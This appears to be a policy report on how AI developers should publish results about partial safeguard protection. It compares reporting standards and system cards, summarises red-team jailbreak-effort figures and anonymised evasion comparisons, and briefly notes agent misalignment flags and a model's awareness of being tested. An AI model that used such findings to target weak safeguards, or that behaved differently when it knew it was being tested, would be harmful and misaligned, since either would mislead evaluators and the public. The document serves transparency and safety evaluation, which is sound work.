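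STREAM reveals less about the safeguards themselves. A report should give results under important variations, such as different levels of safeguards, but a developer that ran no such tests can still earn full credit by explaining why. The standard covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red-team exercises. A high score shows that a developer described its test well, but the test may still be poor and the model may still be dangerous.

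The EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) is more demanding than NIST's guidance, which only suggests that developers consider testing a model with and without safeguards. The Code requires a comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk from the "fully elicited" model, one whose testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. Signatories must also give suitable independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. This access would give outsiders the baseline they usually lack.

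### Uncertainty, severity and residual risk

STREAM has the clearest rules on chance variation. A report must give a confidence interval or a similar measure for its main results, and for full credit it must also state how many times the testers ran the evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues also expect the average and highest scores to be the most informative in most cases. The average describes typical behaviour, while the highest score may reveal a dangerous answer the model gives only occasionally. In one of their examples, a fictional system averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run.

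In a separate document, NIST recommends a family of statistical models that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST illustrated the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks of general ability. Applying it to attackers, who choose each attempt based on the last, would take further work.

None of STREAM's criteria covers the severity of a harm. The EU Code and NIST's draft both call for an estimate of each risk's probability and severity. But the Code allows estimates in words, and one of its examples is a risk matrix with the entry "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high". A signatory could therefore comply by using the format that Cox criticised, without defining "unlikely" or "high". The Code also allows ranges of probability and of damage in euros, which readers could compare and check.

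Residual risk is the part that matters most to someone deciding whether to release a model. NIST advises developers to assess it with the safeguards in place, and to consider leaving a margin of safety between the risk they measured and the risk they expect in the real world. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. Under the Code, a margin is compulsory and has to allow for attackers getting round the safeguards. Neither document says how large it should be. A developer whose red team needed 30 hours to defeat a safeguard could plan for attackers who need 20 hours or two, and call either gap a margin. (The numbers are invented.)

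Signatories must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for release would no longer hold. This resembles the last sentence of the Larch claim, which names the events that would make the developer withdraw it.

The AI Office can check some of this against raw evidence, because a Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what the test looked like, but they are too few to show how often a safeguard fails. At the 17.1% failure rate that SecureBio found for Astra, there is a 39% chance that none of the five samples would be a failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is 95%. The Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so for any test of partial protection.

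The table compares the four standards. The entries for the UK principles refer to the institute's five steps.

| | UK principles | STREAM | EU Code | NIST draft on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Optional way to meet a legal duty | Voluntary draft |
| Scope | Requirement, attackers and assumptions | Threat and capability behind each test | Topics to refuse, differences between versions | Attacker, task and route to harm |
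| Baseline | No separate step | Active safeguards and attempts to bypass them | Risk with safeguards against fully elicited model | Suggests testing with and without safeguards |
| Category results | No separate step | Each evaluation separately | Each systemic risk separately | Each threat profile separately |
| Uncertainty | No separate step | Interval or similar measure | Assumptions and a safety margin | Limitations and a suggested margin |
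| Severity | No separate step | No criterion | Required, in words or numbers | Recommended, in words or numbers |
| Residual risk | Justification that safeguards suffice | Conclusion about capability or risk | Justification that risk is acceptable | Assessment with safeguards in place |

To report partial protection well, a developer would have to combine these standards. It could take the statistics from STREAM, the comparison with an unprotected model from the Code and the description of the attacker from NIST, but it would still have no rule for separating results within a category. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes one for biology. It recommends that developers use shared benchmarks, break down the results by type of biological risk and report how often the safeguards block harmless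 requests. It also recommends a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model, because customers at different access levels may get different safeguards.

### The case for publishing both results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should test and report dangerous capabilities before they add safeguards, and then test whether the safeguards work. They argue that both tests are needed because the first shows how much harm could result if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the model, while the second shows how readily the model helps with dangerous requests once its safeguards are in place.

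A company that publishes only the results of tests with safeguards on may get credit for the safeguards when the model simply lacked the knowledge to help. If it publishes only the results with safeguards off, readers can't tell whether ordinary users could access a dangerous ability.

Bowen and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, tried the idea on four models that were already ageing by the time the team published. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge using WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions harmless enough not to set off safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

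| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Bowen and colleagues needed both columns to distinguish the models' risks. o1 looked about as risky as GPT-4o in the first column but similar to Claude and Gemini in the second. They concluded that o1 seemed safe to offer through an API as long as nobody could steal or retrain it, that Claude and Gemini might be safe even with broader access, and that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards.

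These conclusions depend on two cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which Bowen and colleagues call arbitrary. With a 50% cut-off for knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be classed with o1 as needing protection from theft. The chemistry questions are also an imperfect baseline because they measure what a model knows, not how often it would help with the dangerous requests if it had no safeguards. The study is good evidence that the two measurements can disagree, which is enough to support the argument, but weak evidence about how dangerous any of the four models was.

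Bowen and colleagues would accept less than full publication, but at a minimum they want companies to disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold the companies set in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5. Publishing the raw scores, as OpenAI did for o1, is better because readers can apply their own threshold. They also want government institutes to have secure access to models without safeguards, so that someone outside the company can check its claim.

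### Cost and hazard

One objection is that testing every model twice takes time that safety teams don't have. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies produce these reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams and outside testers working under pressure. They designed STREAM to require little more effort than a rigorous test already does, and when they wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. This is encouraging, but it is the designers' own estimate. The EU Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail.

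Testing without safeguards should also take much less work than testing with them. Most of the work in a safeguard test goes into the attack, such as the weeks a red team spends searching for a jailbreak. An unprotected model answers without a jailbreak, so testers need only send it the same requests and grade the answers. The main extra work is making the unprotected version, if the developer doesn't already have one.

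Developers often make the version without safeguards by training a model to comply with every request, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that this training may make the model less capable. In two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. A baseline from a weakened model is too low, so it makes the model seem less dangerous and the safeguards less important than they are. A developer that sees such a reversal should report it and treat the higher score as the better guide to what an attacker could get.

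A more serious objection is that publishing evaluation results and sharing unprotected models can be dangerous. Readers may learn how to cause harm, or simply that it is possible, from a report that shows exactly what an unprotected model can do. Attackers can use a report on weak safeguards to decide where to try first. Giving several institutions access to an unprotected model also gives thieves more chances to steal it.

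Each standard has some answer to the first two problems. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from it in the report. NIST recommends that developers publish as much about their safeguards as they can without making the safeguards ineffective. The EU Code avoids much of the problem because developers send the full report to the AI Office rather than the public.

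The strength of the objection depends on what is disclosed. A working jailbreak or an answer about nerve agents should stay secret. A failure rate with the number of cases helps an attacker much less. The hardest case is a statement that a safeguard does not cover some harm or interface, because it helps both attackers and deployers. Publishing it is usually right, since attackers can discover a missing safeguard with a few requests, while a deployer may not look for one until something has gone wrong. OpenAI's disclosure that its misalignment monitor does not cover the Chat Completions API fits this reasoning, whether or not the company had it in mind. If a developer can repair a newly found weakness within days, it makes sense to do so before disclosing it.

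An outside body's statement is useful only if it is specific. Readers would learn nothing useful from "We reviewed the developer's evidence and have no concerns." The body should state which claim it checked and whether it saw the failures, and it can do both without describing the attack method.

### Eight questions for a system card

Readers can test any safety report with eight questions, drawn from the reporting standards and the problems in earlier sections. The table applies them to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and to the two research papers on Anthropic's classifiers, by Sharma and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues. A system card covers a whole product, while each paper examines one kind of safeguard in depth.

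| Question | Astra system card | Anthropic's classifier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Are exclusions named? | Partly: names an interface that one monitor does not cover | Partly: the attack tests concern weapons questions only |
| Is there a baseline? | For some results | Yes: the same model without classifiers in 2025, an older design in 2026 |
| Are results split by category? | Yes | The attack tests cover one group of harms |
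| Are case numbers given? | For misaligned agents, 54,218 tasks | Yes, including 695,000 and 198,000 red-team queries |
| Are there intervals? | Readers can calculate them for misaligned agents | An ordinary interval would not suit a search by attackers |
| Is severity graded? | For agents, but not in the disallowed-content tests | Partly: by how much detail an answer contains |
| Is a serious failure described? | Yes, with examples of agents' behaviour | Yes, with the time it took to find |
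| Is confidence stated? | In words: universal jailbreaks are likely to exist | The 2025 estimate of reduced risk is called an illustration |

The Astra card's reporting is strongest on agents. OpenAI published the number of tasks as well as the number of serious flags, so readers can calculate the uncertainty. Astra had 34 flags, a rate of 0.063% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.088%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73, a rate of 0.135% (95% interval 0.107% to 0.169%). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to Astra's greater awareness of being tested.

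The baselines are less consistent. For unauthorised transactions, OpenAI tested the same model with and without a policy on consent, which shows what the policy contributed. For SecureBio's biological requests, the baseline is the previous model, so Astra's higher refusal rate could come from better safeguards or from any other change between the two models.

Two of the card's biological results also show why STREAM calls for reporting which safeguards were active. Astra refused 98.2% of jailbreak attempts in the most severe category with its production filters off, and 82.9% of SecureBio's requests with its safeguards on. Because the tests used different requests, comparing these figures doesn't show whether the filters made Astra more or less safe. To measure the filters' effect, OpenAI would have to run the same test with them on and off.

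The papers on Anthropic's classifiers have the better baseline and describe the attackers' search more fully, but they are narrower. A school that wanted to know how Claude responds to a pupil in distress would learn nothing from them, however good their results on chemical weapons. A company can publish excellent evidence about one safeguard and still leave most of its customers' questions unanswered, which is a reason to judge its reporting by its system card as well as its best paper.

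OpenAI does well in describing the partial protection its misalignment monitor provides. It explains what the monitor can do in each product and interface, so deployers can look up the ones they use and act accordingly.

Bowen and colleagues quote Meta's description of its Llama 3.1 safety tests as an example of unclear reporting. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". The sentence leaves unclear how large an uplift Meta would have considered meaningful, which malicious actors it had in mind and whether its test was big enough to detect such an uplift. It also matters whether the model had its safeguards on, because Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model and a result that depended on refusals would be weak evidence of what a malicious user could do with a modified copy.

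### What reviews of published reports have found

Meta's sentence was one of several gaps that Bowen and colleagues found when they compared how companies reported on seven models or systems.

| Company | Model or system | What the company had reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Results with and without safeguards |
| OpenAI | Deep Research | A risk rating of "medium", with details promised |
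| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | Results for a "low-refusal" version, without a clear definition |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | Results with safeguards only |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | A general statement |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 | Basic results with safeguards only |
| DeepSeek | R1 | No safety evaluation |

Only one of the seven had results for both the protected and the unprotected model. The survey is now dated, because all of these companies have moved on to newer models. One entry was out of date almost at once, since McCaslin and colleagues discuss a published report on o3, the model behind Deep Research. The survey still shows that the companies had no common practice in 2025. Anthropic had left out results for the protected model and Google had left out those for the unprotected one, so nobody could have compared the two companies' safeguards from their own reports.

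McCaslin and colleagues describe other omissions that make results hard to check. Companies often leave out basic details of their methods, and some change a public benchmark without fully explaining how. For its report on o3, for example, OpenAI converted a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but readers could not compare the score with results on the original version.

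STREAM's scoring system could make such reviews more consistent. Five people used a draft to score two recent reports, and the STREAM team then reworded criteria to make the scoring clearer. To limit the work for reviewers, STREAM counts only what appears in the report, so a developer that describes its human comparison group in a separate paper gets no credit for it. This rule also suits deployers, because someone with only an afternoon to choose a model will not search for the separate paper.

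Better reports would not solve every problem outside reviewers have found. The study of seven developers and six hosting companies showed that outsiders usually cannot confirm that the system in a safety report is the one users reach. GovAI adds that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in and around the model rather than the full set of protections, which includes access controls and monitoring after release. It proposes combining evidence on all these protections into "safeguard levels", each indicating whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. These levels would be easier to use than a long system card, but they would have the same weakness as any other single grade unless developers also published results for each safeguard and each kind of harm.

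## Report formats that help readers understand partial protection

A developer can publish every figure the standards require and still mislead readers who cannot find or interpret the figures. Medical researchers have run experiments on this problem for years. Most drugs protect people only partly. For example, a drug may prevent some heart attacks but not others, and it can have side effects.

### Experiments with the drug facts box

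In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) report that only 13% of the prescription drug advertisements they had examined in US magazines gave any data on how well the drug worked. They proposed a one-page table, the drug facts box, that shows how often good and bad outcomes occurred in people who did and did not take the drug. Both researchers hold shares in a company they co-founded, so tests of the box by other teams are especially valuable.

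They and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box in 2009. The trials included 231 and 219 adults aged 35 to 70, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. In the first trial, everyone saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly better. One group also saw a facts box for each drug, and the other saw the usual small-print summary. Among people with the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those without. The second trial compared a statin with a blood thinner. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, reports that 72% of the box group and 9% of the control group could identify how much the statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

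The control groups did badly partly because their advertisements contained no figures on benefit, so the trials show the effect of giving readers the numbers, but not whether a table presents them better than a paragraph would. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the format alone by giving 2,305 UK residents the same information about antibiotics or a flu vaccine, either as a table or as text. With the information in front of them, the table group answered 79.6% of 12 questions correctly and the text group 69.7%, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The table seemed to help people at every level of education.

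The advantage nearly disappeared when people had to rely on memory. About six weeks later, the two groups answered 29.8% and 27.7% of the questions correctly. Deployers should have the results at hand when they choose a system, because staff who read them a month earlier will have forgotten most of the figures.

The table did not change people's decisions. About 63% of the table group and 61% of the text group would have recommended the treatment to a relative. This fits with the 2009 trials, because Brick and colleagues deliberately chose treatments with no clearly best option, whereas one of the heartburn drugs was better. A clear table can help a buyer avoid a bad choice, but there is no reason to expect it to lead all buyers to the same choice.

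Numbers may also make evidence look stronger. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (Krishnamurti, White and colleagues, 2025) tested three information sheets about the drug on 311 people. Adding figures for risks and benefits to a one-page sheet raised the average score on seven questions from 5.40 to 6.34, although the sheet without figures also contained the answers. Readers found both versions equally easy to read. They rated the strength of the evidence at 4.41 out of 5 with the figures and 3.65 without them, although the evidence was the same. An AI developer could similarly gain undeserved trust by printing precise failure rates from a poor test, so a report should state the quality of the evidence next to each rate.

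### Reductions, percentages and counts

In *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a Cochrane review of experiments, Akl, Oxman and colleagues concluded that a relative reduction may seem larger than the same result in absolute terms and is more likely to persuade readers. They were uncertain whether relative reductions help people make decisions that match their own values. Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of an advertisement claiming that a statin cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The risk had fallen from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years.

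The experiments also support reporting the baseline. The US Food and Drug Administration ran three studies of drug advertising for its report to Congress, *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*. In one, adding the rates for people who took a placebo seemed to help both consumers and doctors recall the results. In another, adding the difference between two rates, or a phrase such as "more likely", did not improve recall beyond giving the rates alone. A safety report can therefore show the failure rates with and without the safeguard side by side and omit a column for the reduction.

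For a simple table, the evidence does not clearly favour either percentages or natural frequencies (counts such as "4 in 200"), though risk communicators often recommend natural frequencies. Aubertin, Frese and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension*, randomly gave 227 people a facts box with natural frequencies, percentages or bar charts, and the three groups understood it about equally well. This was a small pilot with mostly well-educated participants, but Schwartz and Woloshin had earlier found in a national trial with 2,944 people that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better.

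Printing "4 of 200" in a safety report also shows the size of the test, but the wording has to make this clear. Some participants in the study by Brick and colleagues took "out of 100" to mean that researchers had studied only 100 people, when it only expressed a rate. About 8% of those who left comments mentioned sample size. A developer should write "4 of the 200 requests we sent" for a count and use a percentage for a rate.

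Natural frequencies are more useful for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that someone with a positive medical test is ill. Akl and colleagues found that people probably understand these better as counts. The same problem arises when safety reports describe false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter flags 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, the filter flags 95 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged conversation in 100 is harmful. Many readers who saw only the percentages would assume that a flagged conversation is probably harmful. A developer that bans users because of such flags should publish these counts.

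### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers and others who work with AI, about labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. The labels showed how well an AI model performed and how much energy it used. Interviewees liked their simplicity, and one compared them to the labels on washing machines, but some misunderstood parts of them. Trust depended heavily on how easy the labels were to use and who issued them.

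Other studies examine labels that tell readers content was made by AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 people for *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* and found that such a label made a news article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy it described. People in the focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) liked the idea of labelling AI-made images, but most did not consider labels a perfect answer to misinformation.

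None of these studies tested whether readers understand results about safeguards, so applying the medical findings to AI safety reports is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for reading a rate from a table, which is much the same task whether the rate describes strokes or scam emails. It is weaker for decisions, because deployers, unlike patients, choose on behalf of their customers. A safety report may also have to cover attackers who adapt and categories that nobody has tested, and the drug trials did not examine how readers deal with either.

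Complexity is another limit. After its studies, the FDA decided not to require a standard box for all prescription drugs. Many drugs have several uses, trials and warnings, though the FDA accepted that a box could work for a drug with one use and straightforward trial data. Schwartz and Woloshin thought the public should not have to wait for better information. For AI, both views suggest keeping each page narrow. A developer whose safeguards differ between its app and its programming interface should publish a page for each.

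Researchers could test the inference directly without much difficulty. *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results*, a systematic review, includes a study at a workshop in Nairobi where health professionals each received three topics in three formats: a full review of the evidence, a review with a summary-of-findings table, and a "graded-entry" format. AI researchers could similarly give buyers a headline about one system, a one-page table about another and a full system card about a third. They could then ask the buyers how often each system helped with fraud, whether anyone had tested it on self-harm, and which system they would choose for a school.

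The summary-of-findings table is also a useful model for AI reports. It lists the main outcomes of a medical review and rates the certainty of the evidence for each as high, moderate, low or very low (Hilgart, Miles and Chase, 2024, *How to present an informative summary of findings table for systematic reviews*). Researchers have not treated the layout as settled, and Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues planned a randomised trial to compare a new version with the standard one (2015, *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format*).

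### A complete report page

The following page describes Alder 2, an invented assistant. All its results are invented too.

> Alder 2: safeguard results for the web app, in English. 1 September 2026.
>
> Protection is weakest for fraud, where Alder 2 still helped with 160 of the 200 requests we sent. The most severe failures were on hacking requests, where it helped with 24 of 200. Protection is strongest for biological weapons, where it helped with 4 of 200. We have not tested self-harm.

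| Harm category | Intended protection | Failures without safeguards | Failures with safeguards (95% interval) | Severe failures with safeguards | Evasion effort | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Refuse to write scam messages | 170 of 200 (85%) | 160 of 200 (80%; 73.9 to 85.0%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | None: plain requests usually work | High that protection is weak |
| Cyber | Keep people without security training from getting attack code | 190 of 200 (95%) | 60 of 200 (30%; 24.1 to 36.7%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | Expert: 45 minutes | High that protection is partial |
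| Biology | Keep people without laboratory training from getting weapons instructions | 180 of 200 (90%) | 4 of 200 (2%; 0.8 to 5.0%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | Expert: 9 hours. Novice: not tested | Moderate that protection is strong |
| Self-harm | Withhold methods and offer support | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No evidence |

> We sent each request once, without a jailbreak, to Alder 2 and to a version without safeguards. Two people read every answer. We call a failure severe if the answer could contribute to a death, or to a loss above $100,000, without further help. Evasion effort is the time our specialist needed to find a jailbreak that worked on most requests in the category. With safeguards on, 25 fraud requests changed from a harmful answer to a safe one and 15 changed the other way, so the safeguards may have had no effect on fraud. We have not tested other languages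 or the programming interface. These results expire on 1 March 2027.

Without the note about fraud, a reader could take the fall from 170 to 160 as a small but real improvement. If the safeguards had no effect, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and at least 25 would go in the right direction about 8% of the time. The developer can check this only because it sent the same requests to both versions and recorded each result.

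The confidence column rates the evidence for a stated conclusion. The evidence about fraud is very good, and it supports the conclusion that the protection is poor. If the column contained only the word "high", a hurried reader might think that Alder 2 was highly reliable against fraud. Confidence is lower for biology, even though the failure rate is much lower, because the claim concerns people without laboratory training and the developer has not tested how long they would need to get past the safeguards.

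### What readers would conclude from the headline

Across the three tested categories, Alder 2 gave 540 harmful answers without safeguards and 224 with them. The developer could publish the headline "harmful answers cut by 59%", and the arithmetic would be correct.

The safeguards reduced harmful answers about fraud by 6%, if they had any effect, but an online marketplace worried about scams would think that they stop more than half of them. Nobody tested self-harm, but a school would probably assume that the figure included it. A government official responsible for preventing biological attacks would underestimate the biological safeguards. Believing that about four in ten dangerous answers still get through, the official might press the company to improve them, although the attack code that Alder 2 gives out is a more urgent problem.

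The 59% reduction in the headline depends on the developer having sent 200 requests in each category, so it doesn't measure the reduction in everyday use, though an ordinary user might read it that way. If 90% of real harmful requests concerned fraud, 5% hacking and 5% biology, the same failure rates would give a reduction of only 14%.

The developer could also have advertised a 98% reduction by counting only biology. That would be accurate if the headline named the category, but readers would still need the findings for the other categories. If there is room for only one line, the developer could write: "Alder 2 blocks most requests about biological weapons and many about hacking, but few about fraud; self-harm is untested."

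### Choices behind the layout

The summary starts with fraud, the weakest category, because some readers will stop there. It also lists hacking, which has the most severe failures. Fraud accounts for 160 failures, 8 of them severe, while hacking accounts for 60, 24 of them severe. A buyer who saw only the total number of failures would worry most about fraud, while one who saw only the severe failures would not learn that the fraud safeguard hardly works.

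Showing the two counts side by side also keeps minor problems from obscuring serious ones. Schwartz and Woloshin criticise an advertisement for an antipsychotic drug that listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, among side effects such as headache and nausea. Their own box shows that the drug caused it in an additional 21% of patients. An AI report that lists "policy violations" without distinguishing rude jokes from working attack code has the same problem. A single cut-off for severity is still crude, because an answer that could contribute to one death counts the same as one that could contribute to thousands. A developer should describe the worst failure in words if it can do so safely.

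Self-harm has its own row because readers may not notice if it is missing. In the study by Brick and colleagues, the survey company accidentally left out the line naming the sources of the medical evidence, and only about 3% of the people who commented mentioned it. Nobody had asked them to look for omissions, so others may have noticed and said nothing. Even so, a developer should not rely on readers to compare its table with a complete list of harms.

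Each of the four result cells in the self-harm row contains the words "Not tested". Readers could take a blank or a dash to mean that there were no failures, and a zero would mean exactly that. Colour can also mislead. If green means strong protection and red means weak protection, a white or grey cell for self-harm may look harmless next to the red one for fraud. A developer can avoid this by not using colour for ratings. If it does use colour, it should give untested cells a conspicuous pattern and keep the words, which also helps colour-blind readers and anyone who prints in black and white. This advice is a design judgement that an experiment with readers could test.

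A chart of Alder 2's failure rates should run from 0% to 100%, because a shortened axis makes changes look larger. If the axis started at 75%, the fall from 85% to 80% for fraud would look like a halving. Schwartz and Woloshin found that graphs in two journal articles about the antipsychotic exaggerated its benefit in this way, and one showed only 10 points of a 60-point scale.

Disappointing results should be as easy to find as good ones. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a facts box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box states that the two main trials, analysed together, found no meaningful difference between the drug and a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning. It gives the rates of serious harms, such as swelling or bleeding in the brain, on the same page.

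One page cannot hold everything an expert needs. Schwartz and Woloshin proposed a short version of their box for consumers and a more detailed one for doctors, and Fischer and colleagues suggest interactive labels that readers can adapt. An AI developer could link each row of the short page to a full account of the test, including results for each type of request and the grader's error rate. The short page should still include the weak results, because deployers who see nothing worrying on it have little reason to open the longer document.

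### Whether publishing weak categories helps attackers

Anyone who wants to commit fraud can learn from the Alder 2 page that the assistant will probably help, so a developer might prefer to keep that row private. The case for keeping it private depends on attackers reading or hearing about the result, being unable to discover it easily themselves, and doing more harm with it than buyers and the developer could prevent by acting on it.

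For fraud, the second assumption is false. Four in five plain requests succeed, so a fraudster finds out by asking once or twice. Finding out is much harder for a buyer, who would have to write 200 requests per category, send them and have somebody judge the answers just to reproduce the column of results with safeguards. Comparing five systems in four categories would take 4,000 answers, and some companies might close the buyer's account for asking. The buyer could not obtain the no-safeguards results at all. Keeping the row private would therefore hide the weakness mainly from the people who could protect themselves against it.

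The argument is more persuasive for the column on evasion effort, because that information takes real work to obtain and the harm could be very large. In an invented example, an expert needs nine hours to break the biological safeguards of each of two models and ten minutes to break those of a third. An expert who picked a model at random and kept going until it broke would need about six hours on average, but one with a published comparison would need ten minutes. Without the comparison, a less skilled attacker might fail to break the first two models and give up before learning that the third was easy.

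FAR.AI publishes a comparison of this kind that names the models. It estimates, though, that an attacker could find a working jailbreak for the weaker models in most categories for a few hundred dollars, which suggests that the leaderboard gives a serious attacker little help. It may be more useful to people who would not otherwise have thought to look for a jailbreak.

Publicity could also increase the number of attempts. If news reports about the fraud result led to 10% more fraud requests and Alder 2 did not change, harmful answers would also rise by 10%. If the developer responded by halving the failure rate, harmful answers would instead fall by 45%, since 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. These numbers are also invented. Publication is therefore most valuable when someone can act on the result. The developer can improve its safeguard, and a deployer can add its own or choose another product.

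Secrecy also makes it easier to hide embarrassing results. According to Schwartz and Woloshin, drug companies write the labels for their own products and the FDA approves them. The label for one cancer drug warned that a higher, unapproved dose could damage the kidneys, but did not mention that deaths in the trials had risen from 19% to 33% at that dose. No attacker could have exploited this information. If companies leave out bad results even without a security reason, a general permission to withhold weak categories would probably cover many results that are merely bad for sales.

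### Compromises between full publication and secrecy

Delaying publication, one of several compromises developers and testers already use, suits a newly found jailbreak that the developer can soon repair. It does little good for a safeguard that never worked, because buyers would wait for the information and gain nothing from the delay. The developer should set the end of the delay in advance so that an unrepaired weakness does not stay secret indefinitely.

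The developer of Alder 2 could redact the specialist's jailbreak and the text of the harmful answers, and still publish the number of requests and failures. If an independent body receives the redacted details, as under STREAM, it can object when a redaction protects only the company's reputation.

Anonymised results let readers see how large a problem is without learning which models have it. The UK AI Security Institute published the 40-fold difference in expert effort it found between two models without naming them. Such figures are useful to a government deciding whether to regulate, but not to a company choosing between products. A tester could give the names to serious buyers under a confidentiality agreement, although small firms may not have the time or the lawyers for this. If only a few companies make a given kind of model, readers may also be able to identify an anonymised model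 from its release date alone.

Full reports to authorities, such as those the EU's Code of Practice requires, let experts see results that would be dangerous to publish. The authority can then demand improvements. A school or a marketplace still needs a public version, which should have the same rows as the confidential one. Where the developer has removed a result, it can write "Tested; result held by the regulator" so that readers do not mistake a withheld result for a missing test.

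If a developer withholds only bad results, attackers will learn that withheld rows point to weaknesses and look for them. The developer can prevent this by deciding before the test which kinds of figures to withhold, then withholding them whatever the results are. For Alder 2, it could withhold expert evasion times for biological weapons in every report, whether they were nine hours or nine minutes, and publish everything else on the page.
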